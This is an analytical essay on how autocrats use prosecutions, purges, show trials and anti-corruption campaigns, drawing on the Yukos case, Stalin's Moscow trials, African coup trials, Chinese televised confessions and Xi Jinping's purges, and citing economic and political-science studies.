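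In a separate case on Yukos, the court found in 2011 that the tax authorities had imposed some penalties retroactively and had collected the debt too fast and too harshly. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay the company's shareholders about €1.9 billion. The 2011 judgment had also rejected Yukos's complaint of discrimination, for lack of proof that other companies had been in a comparable position. Defendants who allege selective prosecution generally face this difficulty, because they have to show that other people committed the same offence, and most of the evidence is in the files of the prosecutors who chose not to charge those people.

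An arbitration tribunal in The Hague was willing to infer a motive from the pattern of events. The majority shareholders held Yukos through offshore companies, so they could bring a claim as foreign investors under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy. In July 2014 the tribunal found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, not to collect taxes. It awarded the shareholders $50 billion, after reducing the damages by a quarter because Yukos had abused the low-tax regions. The arbitrators thus treated the prosecution as a pretext even though they considered the tax offences real, as one would expect in a selective case.

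A Dutch court annulled the Yukos shareholders' award against Russia in 2016, and an appeal court restored it in 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge on 17 October 2025. With interest, Russia now owes more than $65 billion, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025). London's High Court has confirmed the shareholders' right to enforce the award, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *English Court Recognises Hague Arbitration Award in the Yukos Case* (2026). Russia is appealing, and the Court of Appeal has ordered it to deposit nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. In March 2026 a Brussels court refused to let two of the shareholder companies seize Russian assets frozen at the securities depository Euroclear.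 Their appeal was still pending in October, according to the Russian state agency Prime's *Former Yukos Shareholders Demand Russian Assets at Euroclear* (2026).

The prospect of such awards apparently did not reassure investors in other Russian companies. Ganga and Kalyanpur examined the share prices of Russian energy companies around three decisions: the tribunal's 2009 ruling that it could hear the case, the 2014 award and the 2016 annulment. If treaty protection made Russian companies safer, their shares should have risen after the first two and fallen after the third. They found no consistent effect, but they had only 13 companies for 2009 and 19 for the later dates, so they could have missed a small effect.

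### Whose shares fell

In *Is Political Risk Company-Specific?* (2005), the economists Alexei Goriaev and Konstantin Sonin measured how news about the affair moved the shares of Yukos and other Russian companies, to find out who else seemed to be in danger as it unfolded. This kind of event study compares a share's actual return with the return its past behaviour would predict. If a stock usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, it should fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%. If it falls by 4% instead, the other 2.8 percentage points are an "abnormal return" that the news might explain.

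Yukos shares had large negative abnormal returns when law-enforcement agencies acted against its managers, even when the actions were not formally directed at the company. The result did not depend on a few dramatic days, such as those of the arrests. Among other private companies, the less transparent ones were more sensitive to the news, especially to charges against Yukos employees. Less transparent state-owned companies, such as Gazprom, were significantly less sensitive.

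Investors seem to have worried about companies that had something to hide and also belonged to someone from whom the state might take them. If murky accounts alone had made investors nervous, Gazprom's shares should have reacted as strongly as those of the private companies. Goriaev and Sonin also found that law-enforcement actions hit large private companies, especially those privatised through loans for shares, while regulators' actions affected the oil industry more generally. Investors apparently treated a criminal case against a Yukos manager as a sign of risk for anyone with a similar past.

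But a share price reflects what investors expect to happen to a company, and they can expect trouble even if its owner doesn't change his behaviour. The study can't show whether any oligarch stopped funding a party or moved money abroad. Falling prices also don't show that the punishment was working as a deterrent. Investors had little reason to sell if they believed that an owner could protect himself by obeying, and that he would obey. They had more reason to sell if they thought the state might take the company anyway, which would give the owner less reason to obey.

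### Why rulers might prefer prison to execution

Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison and was then released. Stalin would probably have had him shot. An execution can frighten the people it is meant to deter into attacking the ruler, even though it might seem to be a stronger warning than prison.

Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, collected data on 572 members of the top ruling bodies of 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. Rulers purged 91 of them, or about 16%. They imprisoned 31 of these, executed 22, exiled 10 and left 28 without further punishment. Prison was therefore the commonest penalty, but only because of how rulers treated the founding generation, meaning people who were already in the ruling body when the regime began:

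| | Founding generation | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 145 | 427 |
| Purged | 46 | 45 |
| Imprisoned | 23 | 8 |
| Executed | 2 | 20 |
| Exiled | 9 | 1 |
| No further punishment | 12 | 16 |

Founders were three times as likely as later members to lose their positions, but rulers executed only two of the 46 founders they purged. Goldring and Matthews suggest that founders are dangerous because they have their own followers and know one another from before the regime took power. Purged founders who are left free may try to seize power. In Angola in the 1970s, President Agostinho Neto expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, from the leadership but did not jail him, and Alves launched a coup. Killing founders can lead others to turn on the ruler because they fear the same fate. Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first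 cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared he would be next, overthrew him in 1979 and had him shot.

The 16 regimes are not a random sample, and 160 of the 572 people belonged to the Soviet leadership, but the main results hold when the researchers leave out any one country. Khodorkovsky never sat in a ruling body, so the comparison with him is loose. But like the founders, he had money and allies he did not owe to the ruler.

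Sonin and another economist, Georgy Egorov, modeled the danger of killing rivals in *The Killing Game* (2015). In the model, whoever wins a fight for power decides whether to execute the loser. A loser who survives can try again, so killing him makes the winner safer for a while. But if the winner later loses power, a successor who knows he killed a rival may be too frightened to spare him.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that a ruler who spares his rival has a 40% chance of losing power, and that a successor would then execute him 10% of the time. His risk of being executed is 4%. If he kills the rival, his chance of losing power falls to 30%, but a successor would execute him 60% of the time, so his risk rises to 18%. Having killed the rival, he also has more to lose by giving up power, which may make him harsher still. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue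 that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes for him, so that he values loyalty over competence in his subordinates and makes worse decisions.

Removing too many officials may endanger a leader even when no one is killed. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, studied the cabinets of 402 autocratic leaders from 1967 to 2020. As the share of ministers dismissed in a year rises from its lowest to its highest level, the leader's estimated chance of losing office rises from 6.5% to 23.5%. Moving ministers to other posts is associated with a fall in that chance from 12% to 4%. The link with dismissals disappears after failed coups, when ministers may find a purge easier to understand. This does not prove that dismissals cause a leader's fall, because a leader who senses trouble may dismiss more people, although Baturo and Olar tried to account for that.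 Putin mostly moves officials to other posts. In 2024 he replaced his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, but made him secretary of the Security Council.

### Russian business owners since 2022

Putin has been harsher with business owners since his full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In April 2022 the banker Oleg Tinkov called the war insane on Instagram. He says officials then threatened to nationalise his bank and he had to sell his stake for about 3% of its real value. As in the Yukos case, a famous owner lost most of his fortune soon after criticising the president's policy, but this time no trial was needed.

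Most seizures since then have been harder to interpret. Prosecutors have sued for ownership of car dealers, factories, an airport and a gold producer. By July 2025, according to the Moscow law firm NSP, the state had confiscated assets worth 3.9 trillion roubles, or about $50 billion, over roughly three years. The grounds include corruption, foreign control of strategic companies and flaws in privatisations from the 1990s, which Putin had supposedly promised not to reopen. In 2024, for example, a court took a large metals plant in Chelyabinsk from its owners because regional officials had privatised it without the federal government's consent some thirty years earlier. Later that year the Constitutional Court ruled that the usual time limits do not apply when prosecutors seek property on grounds of corruption, which has made old offences more useful to them.

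Some of the owners had shown a little independence. Sergei Petrov, the founder of the car dealer Rolf, had declined to vote for the annexation of Crimea as a member of parliament in 2014. But in July 2025 a court also ordered the seizure of the gold producer Yuzhuralzoloto from Konstantin Strukov, a regional politician in Putin's own party. The best-known oligarchs who stayed quiet about the war have mostly kept their companies, so obedience may still protect people at the very top, but regional owners like Strukov have less reason to rely on it.

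## Show trials and public confessions

Oleg Tinkov lost his bank without a trial, while Khodorkovsky's two trials took nearly three years in all and gave his lawyers a public stage. A ruler who can quietly ruin or kill people has no obvious reason to use a court, least of all for a show trial, a public trial he holds for its effect on the audience with the verdict already decided. The political scientist Fiona Shen-Bayh starts from this puzzle in *The Process of Punishment*, the first chapter of her 2022 book *Undue Process*.

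Shen-Bayh thinks political trials are mainly about showing the consequences of disobedience. In her account, a trial is a ritual that acts out a simple story, in which someone rebelled, failed and suffered for it. Spectators also see one another watching, and even those who don't believe the story may act as if they do, because everyone else seems to accept it. She doubts the common explanation that courts disguise repression as law, because human rights groups and opposition supporters usually recognize the repression, and a secret detention would attract less attention anyway. She gives less weight to another explanation, that a ruler who goes to court limits his own discretion, which reassures his supporters that he will treat them by known rules.

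She expects rulers to use trials mainly against insiders, such as ministers, party leaders and officers. An opposition party is a common enemy, so the police and army will usually lock up its members without much persuasion. But an accused minister has colleagues who might gain from the ruler's fall, and if he disappears without a trial, they may fear that they are next. A trial gives the ruler a chance to turn them against the minister before punishing him.

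### Coup plotters in seven African states

Shen-Bayh (2018), in *Strategies of Repression*, tests this on 2,563 people whom governments accused of plotting coups in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia between 1957 and 1994, identified mostly from British diplomatic archives and newspapers. She estimates from her model that insiders had a more than 90% chance of going to trial and outsiders an 18% chance. Soldiers account for much of the difference. Their chance was close to 100%, while it was about 60% for members of the ruling party and under 25% for the opposition. Armies have their own courts, so part of the gap may have little to do with ritual. Still, ruling-party members were more than twice as likely as opposition members to be tried.

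Kenya's first president, Jomo Kenyatta, treated opposition leaders and alleged coup plotters very differently. In October 1969 his police arrested the opposition leader Oginga Odinga and other leading members of his party, which the government then banned. In 1971 Kenyatta accused officers and ruling-party politicians of planning a coup and took them to the High Court. During the trial he told a rally of about 60,000 people that noisy frogs do not stop cattle from drinking. The attorney general told the court that the alleged plotters' odds of success had been a million to one. The accused, who had no lawyers, confessed and begged for forgiveness.

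Soon after the verdicts, he postponed local elections by two years. His party's backbenchers had protested in the streets over a similar move in 1965, but this time they hardly objected. Shen-Bayh takes this as a sign that the trial had strengthened him. But he had also banned the main opposition party in the meantime, which could partly explain why there was so little objection.

Presidents later granted pardons or commutations to 686 of the people who had gone to trial, but to only 79 of those who had not. Shen-Bayh concludes that the trial matters more than the penalty. The comparison is a little unfair, since a president can't commute a sentence that no court has passed, but some individual cases fit the conclusion. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana had several senior colleagues tried twice, under two different chief justices, to secure convictions for plotting to kill him, and then commuted their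 death sentences. His need for a second trial also shows that using a court is risky, because the judges may not cooperate.

A ruler can get some of the same effect without judges. In 1979 Saddam Hussein told an assembly of Iraq's ruling party that more than sixty of those present were conspirators. Armed guards led each one out as his name was read, and television broadcast the scene nationwide. Everyone in the hall could see everyone else watching, which seems to be the most important part of Shen-Bayh's theory.

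### Moscow, 1936 to 1938

Show trials were an established part of Soviet politics by 1936, as Chase (2009) points out in *Stalin as producer*. In 1930, for example, a court convicted a group of engineers and economists of plotting a coup. The three Moscow trials were more startling because their best-known defendants had led the revolution alongside Lenin.

| Trial | Defendants | Main accusations | Sentences |
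|---|---|---|---|
| August 1936 | 16, including Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev | Murdering the Leningrad party chief Sergei Kirov; plotting with the exiled Leon Trotsky to kill Stalin | 16 death |
| January 1937 | 17, including Georgy Pyatakov and Karl Radek | Sabotaging industry; working for Germany and Japan | 13 death, 4 prison |
| March 1938 | 21, including Nikolai Bukharin and the former secret police chief Genrikh Yagoda | Plotting to kill Lenin and Stalin; spying; planning to break up the country | 18 death, 3 prison |

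Zinoviev and Kamenev were hardly insiders by then. Stalin had defeated them politically in the 1920s, and they were already in prison over Kirov's murder. But many of the party members who followed the trial had once worked with them, so Shen-Bayh's theory fits better if the audience is what counts. The theory fits the Soviet generals badly. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior officers were as much insiders as anyone in the regime, yet in June 1937 they were tried in secret and shot the same night. Perhaps Stalin thought it too dangerous to spend months preparing a public trial for men who commanded troops.

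Zinoviev and Kamenev at first denied being part of any plot led by Trotsky. By 23 July 1936 Kamenev had given in and accused Zinoviev. Zinoviev confessed three days later, after one of his followers accused him to his face. According to memoirs, the two men agreed to confess in return for a promise that they and their families would live. Historians have found no definitive proof that interrogators tortured them.

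The evidence of coercion is much stronger for the third trial. Bukharin held out for three months against physical pressure and threats to his wife and baby son. Stalin personally corrected his confession, and Bukharin withdrew it after reading the new version, so a double team of interrogators started again. Nikolai Krestinsky, a former ambassador, pleaded not guilty on the first day in court but changed his plea the next day, after interrogators had dislocated his shoulder.

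Krestinsky's lapse was unusual because the organisers tried to keep unreliable defendants out of the courtroom. They had planned to try Radek alongside the old Bolshevik Alexander Beloborodov, but left Beloborodov out because he would not make the confession they wanted. The public saw only defendants who had given in, and so would have overestimated how many of the accused did.

The less famous defendants included mining engineers, railway officials, regional party leaders and Kremlin doctors, so many Soviet officials could see someone with a job like their own on trial.

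Newspapers printed the testimony at length, and party organisers held meetings in factories and offices where people voted for resolutions demanding death. A worker could raise his hand without believing the charges, but he and his colleagues saw each other vote. This system developed slowly. Goldman (2008), in *The Mass Dissemination of Terror*, finds that for about two years after Kirov's murder in December 1934, factory party committees mostly carried on as usual and only occasionally mentioned Trotskyists and saboteurs.

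### Why a confession is worth the trouble

A convicted defendant who insists he is innocent leaves his supporters a cause and perhaps a martyr. Zinoviev's confession left his followers with nothing to defend. Bukharin seems to have tried to avoid this. He pleaded guilty in general terms but denied any knowledge of specific crimes, and he told the court that relying on confessions was a medieval principle of law.

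Confessions also supply new suspects. Radek implicated Bukharin and Tukhachevsky, and spoke of "quarter-Trotskyites" and "one-eighth-Trotskyites" who had helped without knowing that a terrorist organisation existed. These categories were so loose that almost any official might fall into them. People who realise that a friend might name them under interrogation have good reason to stop confiding in friends, which makes a real conspiracy harder to organise.

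Some of the defendants who confessed had been through tsarist prisons and a civil war. A factory director who watched them submit would probably not expect to hold out himself.

A confession does not have to be believable to serve this last purpose. One defendant in the first trial, Eduard Holtzman, confessed to a conspiratorial meeting at the Hotel Bristol in Copenhagen in 1932. A week after the trial, a Danish newspaper revealed that the hotel had been demolished in 1917. The confession was now worthless as evidence of guilt, but it showed that the police could make a man confess to a meeting that could not have happened as he described.

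An absurd confession can be more frightening than a credible one because it is stronger evidence that the police can break almost anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 30% chance they have this power. He would expect a plausible confession 90% of the time if they do and 60% of the time if they don't, so hearing one raises his estimate only to 39%. He would expect an old revolutionary to admit to absurd crimes 90% of the time if they do but only 5% of the time if they don't, so hearing such a confession raises his estimate to 89%.

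How a frightened official should respond is less clear. An official who thought Zinoviev was guilty would learn not to conspire, but one who thought he was innocent would learn that innocence was no protection. He might conclude that the real offence was having opposed Stalin ten years earlier, which people who had done so could no longer undo.

Opinion abroad was divided. The British lawyer and member of parliament Denis Pritt was confident that the charges would prove true. The *New York Times* compared the third trial to an imaginary one in which the United States executed Jefferson, Madison and most of their associates for conspiring to hand the country back to George III.

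### The secret killings

The Moscow trials produced 47 death sentences, while the official count of executions during the whole purge is 681,692. Most of those executions took place in the "mass operations" of 1937 and 1938, which were mass terror and had little in common with exemplary punishment. The secret police, the NKVD, rounded up former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich), members of suspect ethnic groups and many others. Small panels of officials sentenced them in secret, usually without seeing them, and the authorities often lied to relatives about what had happened. Neighbours noticed the arrests and were afraid, but they could seldom tell what the victims had done.

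Stalin's government may have known that many of the victims were harmless. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) starts from the idea that a dictator, who does not need to win votes, can make his position safer by eliminating part of the population. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) shows that such a dictator with poor information about who his enemies are will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies. It compares the model with records of Stalin's three largest campaigns of repression.

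For example, a town of 1,000 people might have 100 enemies of the regime. The police have a crude test that picks out 80% of the enemies and 20% of everyone else, which gives them 80 enemies and 180 harmless people. If the dictator considers leaving an enemy free three times as bad as punishing a harmless person, he will arrest all 260. With a better test that picked out the same 80 enemies but only 2% of everyone else, he would arrest just 18 harmless people.

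Even the crude test gives people a reason to obey, because an enemy in this town faces an 80% risk of arrest and a loyal person only 20%. That reason disappears if the test depends on something people can't change, such as having once been a kulak, since loyal and disloyal former kulaks then face the same risk.

Targets for arrests give police officers a reason to arrest whoever is easiest to find. According to VoxEU's *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns*, Moscow judged secret police officers by whether they fulfilled the "limits" in their terror plans, much as it judged industrial managers by their economic plans.

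### Prague and Chinese television

In November 1952 Czechoslovakia tried Rudolf Slánský, until recently the general secretary of its Communist Party, and 13 other officials for a supposed Zionist conspiracy. Eleven of the 14 were of Jewish origin. Soviet advisers organised the trial, and President Klement Gottwald sacrificed Slánský, an old friend, because he feared that he would be purged himself. The organisers chose the other defendants partly to threaten different groups in the state bureaucracy. Radio stations broadcast the trial daily. Several defendants asked for the death penalty, and the state hanged 11 of the 14 on 3 December. By 5 December the party and the court had received 8,520 resolutions about the case, but people living under a dictatorship may sign resolutions they don't believe in.

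The other three went to prison, and all were free by 1960. One of them, Artur London, moved to France and in 1968 published *The Confession*, a memoir of how his interrogators had broken him and made him memorize his testimony. A confession stops being useful once the person who made it is beyond the state's control and no longer afraid.

Chinese state television has revived the public confession since Xi Jinping came to power, usually airing it before any trial. ChinaFile's *Beijing’s Televised Confessions* includes an early example from July 2013, when an executive of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline confessed on the evening news. *The Return of the Show Trial* describes the January 2016 confession of Gui Minhai, a Hong Kong bookseller who had disappeared in Thailand three months earlier. He told viewers that he had returned to China voluntarily to face charges over a traffic accident a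 decade before. People who have made such confessions say in interviews that the police had them memorise lines and wear costumes.

Many of these people were activists or publishers, whom Shen-Bayh would class as outsiders and expect the state to punish without a public display. Television may have changed this, because it lets the police reach a large audience without risking a hearing where the detainee could answer back.

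The message of the Chinese broadcasts also differs from Stalin's. *The Indoctrination Dimension of Repression* (2023) finds two stories in them, one in which dissidents are immoral traitors and another in which the state has reformed them and they play the part of law-abiding citizens. The Moscow defendants confessed and most were shot, whereas the second Chinese story suggests that people who submit can return to normal life. That gives viewers a better reason to obey, if they believe it.

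Safeguard Defenders' *The evolving nature of China's public confessions* reports that some public confessions now appear on social media. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the technology company ByteDance, was not in custody when he posted an apology in April 2018, but regulators had shut down one of ByteDance's apps and he risked losing the company.

Researchers have studied the broadcasts much more than their viewers. The closest evidence on how viewers react comes from a survey experiment on propaganda in general, in which Chinese internet users thought propaganda influenced other citizens' support for the government more than their own. If the same is true of confessions, a viewer who doesn't believe Gui's may still assume that others do, and so not expect them to join a protest.

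## Purging officials through anti-corruption cases: China under Xi Jinping

When Chinese officials fall from power, the Communist Party investigates them for corruption, expels them and passes them to a court that almost always convicts. The process is seldom as theatrical as the Moscow trials. Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012 and soon promised to go after both "tigers" and "flies", meaning corrupt leaders and corrupt minor officials. Bribery was so common that his investigators, like the Russian prosecutors who charged Khodorkovsky, could expect to find a true charge against many people.

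Deterrence is official policy. In an October 2026 communique, the party's Central Committee restated the campaign's aims, calling for officials who do not dare to be corrupt and are also unable and unwilling to be.

### From inspection to study session

A case may begin with a tip, another suspect's confession or a visit from an inspection team. *Anti-Corruption Campaign, Stereotyping, and the Resurgence of the SOEs* (Fang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the teams worked. In May 2013 the party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection began sending them to provinces, ministries and large state companies. A team usually stayed for two months, auditing accounts, questioning people and asking the public for information. It reported evidence about provincial leaders to the central commission and passed evidence about lower officials to local commissions. By September 2014 the teams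 had covered all 31 provinces.

The discipline commissions are party bodies, so they enforce party rules as well as the law. Those rules forbid disloyalty, factions and lavish banquets along with bribery, which gives investigators a wide choice of charges. Since 2018 the central commission has shared its staff with a state agency, the National Supervisory Commission, which has power over all public employees, including those outside the party.

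The supervisory commission and its local branches can detain suspects under a system called liuzhi, roughly "retention in custody". It replaced shuanggui, under which the party detained its own members with no basis in law. Liuzhi has a legal basis but operates outside the ordinary police and courts, and detainees have no right to see a lawyer. At first investigators could hold someone for up to six months. Since June 2025 they have been able to hold suspects for up to eight months if they face ten years or more in prison, and to restart the detention period once if they discover another major offence. Investigators also detain business owners suspected of paying bribes. The commission reported 38,000 liuzhi detentions in 2024.

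If investigators find serious wrongdoing, the party normally expels the official, publishes a short list of offences and sends the case to prosecutors. By the time the trial opens, hardly anyone doubts the verdict. In a typical case, Gao Xingfu, a former vice-governor of Zhejiang province, had a public hearing in September 2026. In November the court found that he had taken bribes worth 193 million yuan (about $29 million) over 21 years, according to Xinhua's *Former senior provincial legislator handed death sentence with reprieve* (2026). The judges said this warranted death but suspended the sentence for two years because Gao had confessed, he had disclosed offences unknown to investigators, and the state had recovered most of the money. Courts normally commute such sentences to life imprisonment, so other officials can see that a full confession may save their lives.

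The party teaches officials less through trials than through documentary series in which disgraced officials explain how they went wrong, prison visits for serving officials, and meetings where they study recent cases. Zhou Yongkang, the most senior official to fall, had a closed trial in 2015, after which state television showed him, suddenly white-haired, accepting the verdict. Hu (2026), in *The Fifth Plenum*, an article in the critical magazine Bitter Winter, expects "endless study sessions, and lifelong scrutiny" after the October 2026 meeting. Officials at a study session hear the party's own explanation of a case, whereas Chinese journalists have to guess why a colleague got into trouble, but the officials may still draw other conclusions in private.

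### Tigers and flies

Between January and September 2026, the discipline agencies opened 800,000 cases and punished 680,000 people, according to official figures in *Discipline Agencies Punished 680,000 People in the First Three Quarters* (Dong and Sun, 2026). Only 105 of those punished held provincial or ministerial rank or higher. About 467,000 came from villages, companies and other places outside government offices. When milder measures are included, the agencies dealt with people 1.385 million times. Half of these cases ended in nothing worse than criticism or a warning talk, and about 4% fell into the gravest category, which covers suspected crimes.

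Senior officials face a much greater risk of punishment than ordinary party members. About 505,000 people received party punishments in those nine months, or roughly 0.5% of the party's 100 million members. In October the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 of its full and alternate members, almost 9% of the 376 elected in 2022. Only 279 attended the meeting, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Some of the others had died or were ill, but observers treat an unexplained absence as a sign of trouble. *China removes 6 generals* (Zhang, 2026) reports that General Xu Xueqiang missed a major party meeting in October 2025 and lost his seat in the legislature the following June.

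Most of the best-known tigers sat in the Politburo, the party's leadership group of about two dozen people, or on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces:

| Official | Highest post | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou Yongkang | Politburo Standing Committee, in charge of domestic security | Life in prison, 2015 |
| Xu Caihou | Vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission | Expelled 2014, died before trial |
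| Guo Boxiong | Vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission | Life in prison, 2016 |
| Ling Jihua | Chief aide to the previous president, Hu Jintao | Life in prison, 2016 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission | Expelled 2025 |
| Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu | Defence ministers | Suspended death sentences, May 2026 |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission | Expelled September 2026 |
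| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Expelled September 2026 |

Zhou was the first member of the Standing Committee, the small group at the head of the Politburo, to face corruption charges since the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. Until then, senior politicians could reasonably have assumed that such a high position made them untouchable. Fang and colleagues count 28 provincial-level officials accused of corruption between 2008 and 2012, and 44 in 2014 alone.

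### Rivals or crooks

Some observers see the campaign as a purge of rival factions, while the party presents it as law enforcement. Proof that the defendants took bribes doesn't show which view is right, because a leader who wants to remove a rival can choose to investigate him first. Researchers have instead asked whether officials' connections predict which of them are brought down.

Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu mapped the ties of officials accused in the first years of the campaign and concluded that it was mainly a sincere attempt to stop corruption from undermining promotion by merit. But they found that officials with personal ties to Xi appeared to be exempt, while ties to the other six members of the Standing Committee gave no special protection. Jiangnan Zhu and Dong Zhang studied changes of provincial leadership and estimated that competition between new leaders and their predecessors'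 networks could increase investigations of senior officials by up to 20%. Their study covers provincial politics, so it shows that Chinese leaders use corruption cases against rivals, but not how far Xi does.

An apparent exemption for the leader's friends is also weaker evidence than it looks. They may be less corrupt or have had less time in profitable jobs. They are also few, so they could all escape by chance. If investigators picked 20 out of 100 officials at random, and ten of the 100 were the leader's friends, all ten would escape about 10% of the time.

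The two explanations can be combined. Investigators may have pursued people who were corrupt, but started with those Xi had no reason to protect. That resembles the Yukos case, except that China has punished far more people outside politics, including 467,000 villagers and company employees, whose punishment is hard to explain as a purge of rivals.

Any protection Xi's friends once had has weakened. Zhang Youxia's father was a close friend of Xi's father. The generals expelled in October 2026 included Zhong Shaojun, who had worked for Xi since his years as a provincial leader in Zhejiang. By then Xi had been in power for almost fourteen years and had promoted most of the people he was removing, so the rivalries of 2012 can't explain much of the recent purge, though new rivalries among his own followers might.

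### Officials whom nobody charged

A corruption case is supposed to stop other officials from taking bribes, but it can also deter honest work that looks suspicious. Suppose that approving a housing project adds 3 units of value to an official's career and that an investigation would do 100 units of damage. If approval raises the chance of an investigation by half a percentage point, the expected damage is 0.5, and an honest official approves the project. If the inspectors' arrival makes that increase five points, the expected damage is 5, and the same official does not approve it.

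Erik Wang, in *Frightened Mandarins*, finds this kind of caution after inspections below the provincial level from 2012 to 2017. Inspectors reached different places at different times, which let him separate their effect from national trends. Officials proposed less land for development after the inspectors came. His analysis suggests that a fall in corruption does not explain the change. He argues that officials rely on informal practices to get everyday tasks done, and that close monitoring frightens them away from these practices too. He reports similar effects on tax collection and environmental regulation.

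Officials also became more careful about whom they sold land to. Fang and colleagues compared sales of residential land, where bribery was common, with sales of industrial land, where it was rare. After the campaign began, the share of residential plots going to state-owned companies rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to industrial plots, an increase of more than 60% on its earlier average. People generally assumed that private developers paid bribes, so selling to one could make even an honest official look guilty. The rise was larger in cities whose leaders had better promotion prospects and therefore more to lose.

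City leaders whom investigators had not caught by the end of 2020 responded much more strongly to this stereotype. Fang and colleagues call these leaders "clean", though some may have been corrupt and escaped detection. State-owned developers also had longer delays and charged higher markups, particularly in the cities with "clean" leaders, so the campaign had apparently deterred some officials from choosing the better developer.

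Using monthly data on inspections in counties, Chen and Zhong (2017), in *The Economic Impact of China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, found that visits reduced new business registrations, measured by registered capital, by 0.9%, mainly in industries prone to corruption, such as construction. Car purchases fell by 3.4%. The fall was similar for cheap and expensive cars, so officials hiding their luxuries does not fully explain it.

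### Did land become dearer or cheaper?

Chen and Zhong also found that inspections made land sold by local governments 3.9% more expensive. *Corruption, Land, and Housing* (Shi, Wang and Zhu, 2025) found that the campaign cut land prices by 669 yuan per square metre, or 29.5% of the average, and house prices by 12%.

Shi and colleagues describe two opposing effects on land prices. The "cleaning effect" raises prices because officials stop selling land cheaply in return for bribes. Officials also keep private firms out of the market for fear of looking corrupt, which reduces competition among buyers and lowers prices. Shi and colleagues call this the "chilling effect" and think it outweighed the cleaning effect.

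A third study, Manso's (2026) *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market*, finds that corruption indictments in a city raised the average price of land by 6.78% and were followed by fewer sales by "listing". In an ordinary auction, rival bidders meet on a fixed day, while in a listing they first submit bids over about ten working days. If only one bidder is still active at the end of that period, that bidder gets the land, so officials can help a friend by delaying everyone else's paperwork.

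The studies measure different things. Chen and Zhong follow counties from month to month, and Manso examines indictments in cities, so both may mainly capture the end of corrupt discounts. Shi and colleagues compare whole provinces from 2005 to 2019, which gives private developers more time to give up. But inspectors had visited every province by September 2014, so the last five years have no uninspected province for comparison. Other changes in provincial land markets could also have affected the estimate. A modest rise soon after an inspection therefore looks better supported than a lasting fall of almost 30%.

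Manso also reports significant accuracy problems in a widely used dataset that Ting Chen and James Kung published in 2019. They used it to estimate that firms linked to Politburo members had paid 55% to 60% less for land and that the crackdown had reduced this favouritism, so those estimates now need checking. These problems don't affect Manso's own price estimate, which comes from newly collected land records.

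### When good conduct stops bringing safety

*Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton 2019) presents a formal model of an autocrat who wants subordinates to work hard and share her aims but can observe only their results. If the penalty is mild, careerists work less hard than believers, so results are a fairly good guide to who shares her aims, and she can purge only the poor performers. If the penalty is severe, careerists work hard to save themselves. Good results are then weaker evidence that someone shares her aims, so she purges some of the good performers too.

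In the model, subordinates still work harder as the purge becomes more violent, because bad results remain more dangerous than good ones. But the autocrat loses the ability to tell which subordinates to keep. A purge stops working as an example only when good conduct no longer does much to reduce the risk of being purged.

As with the former kulaks under Stalin, this could happen if investigators choose targets by something in their past, such as who promoted them. If they pursue everyone whom a disgraced commander promoted, an honest general and a corrupt one with the same patron face much the same risk. Declaring loyalty to Xi would not set either general apart, because anyone can do it.

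Something like this may be happening in the Chinese army. Investigators found that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party and taken bribes for promotions, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes a description of the charge of forming cliques and factions as "unprecedented", although the party made a similar accusation against Sun Lijun, a deputy police minister, in 2021. Other generals can learn from a bribery charge to refuse money, but a charge of belonging to a clique is harder to learn from, because every general has friends and patrons, and the party decides afterwards which of these groups were cliques.

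### The military purge and readiness for war

The current military purge began in mid-2023 with suspicions about equipment purchases, especially for the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's missiles. By July 2026 Xi had removed two vice-chairmen and three other members of the Central Military Commission, a former defence minister and at least a dozen senior commanders, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026). That May, a court convicted the former defence ministers Wei Fenghe, for taking bribes, and Li Shangfu, for taking and paying them, according to Confirmado's *Chinese Courts Sentence Two Former Defence Ministers to Death* (2026).

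Five of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission are now empty. The only members left are Xi, its chairman, and General Zhang Shengmin, who used to run the army's anti-corruption work. Lower down, many senior posts seem to have only acting or unconfirmed commanders, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

The party maintains that the purge has made the army stronger. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, makes the same argument in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). The argument has some basis, because corruption can badly damage an army. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of Chinese military weaknesses, lists defective weapons, false training certificates and invented maintenance records among its effects.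 If the purge ends these problems, some units could become more effective even after losing an experienced commander.

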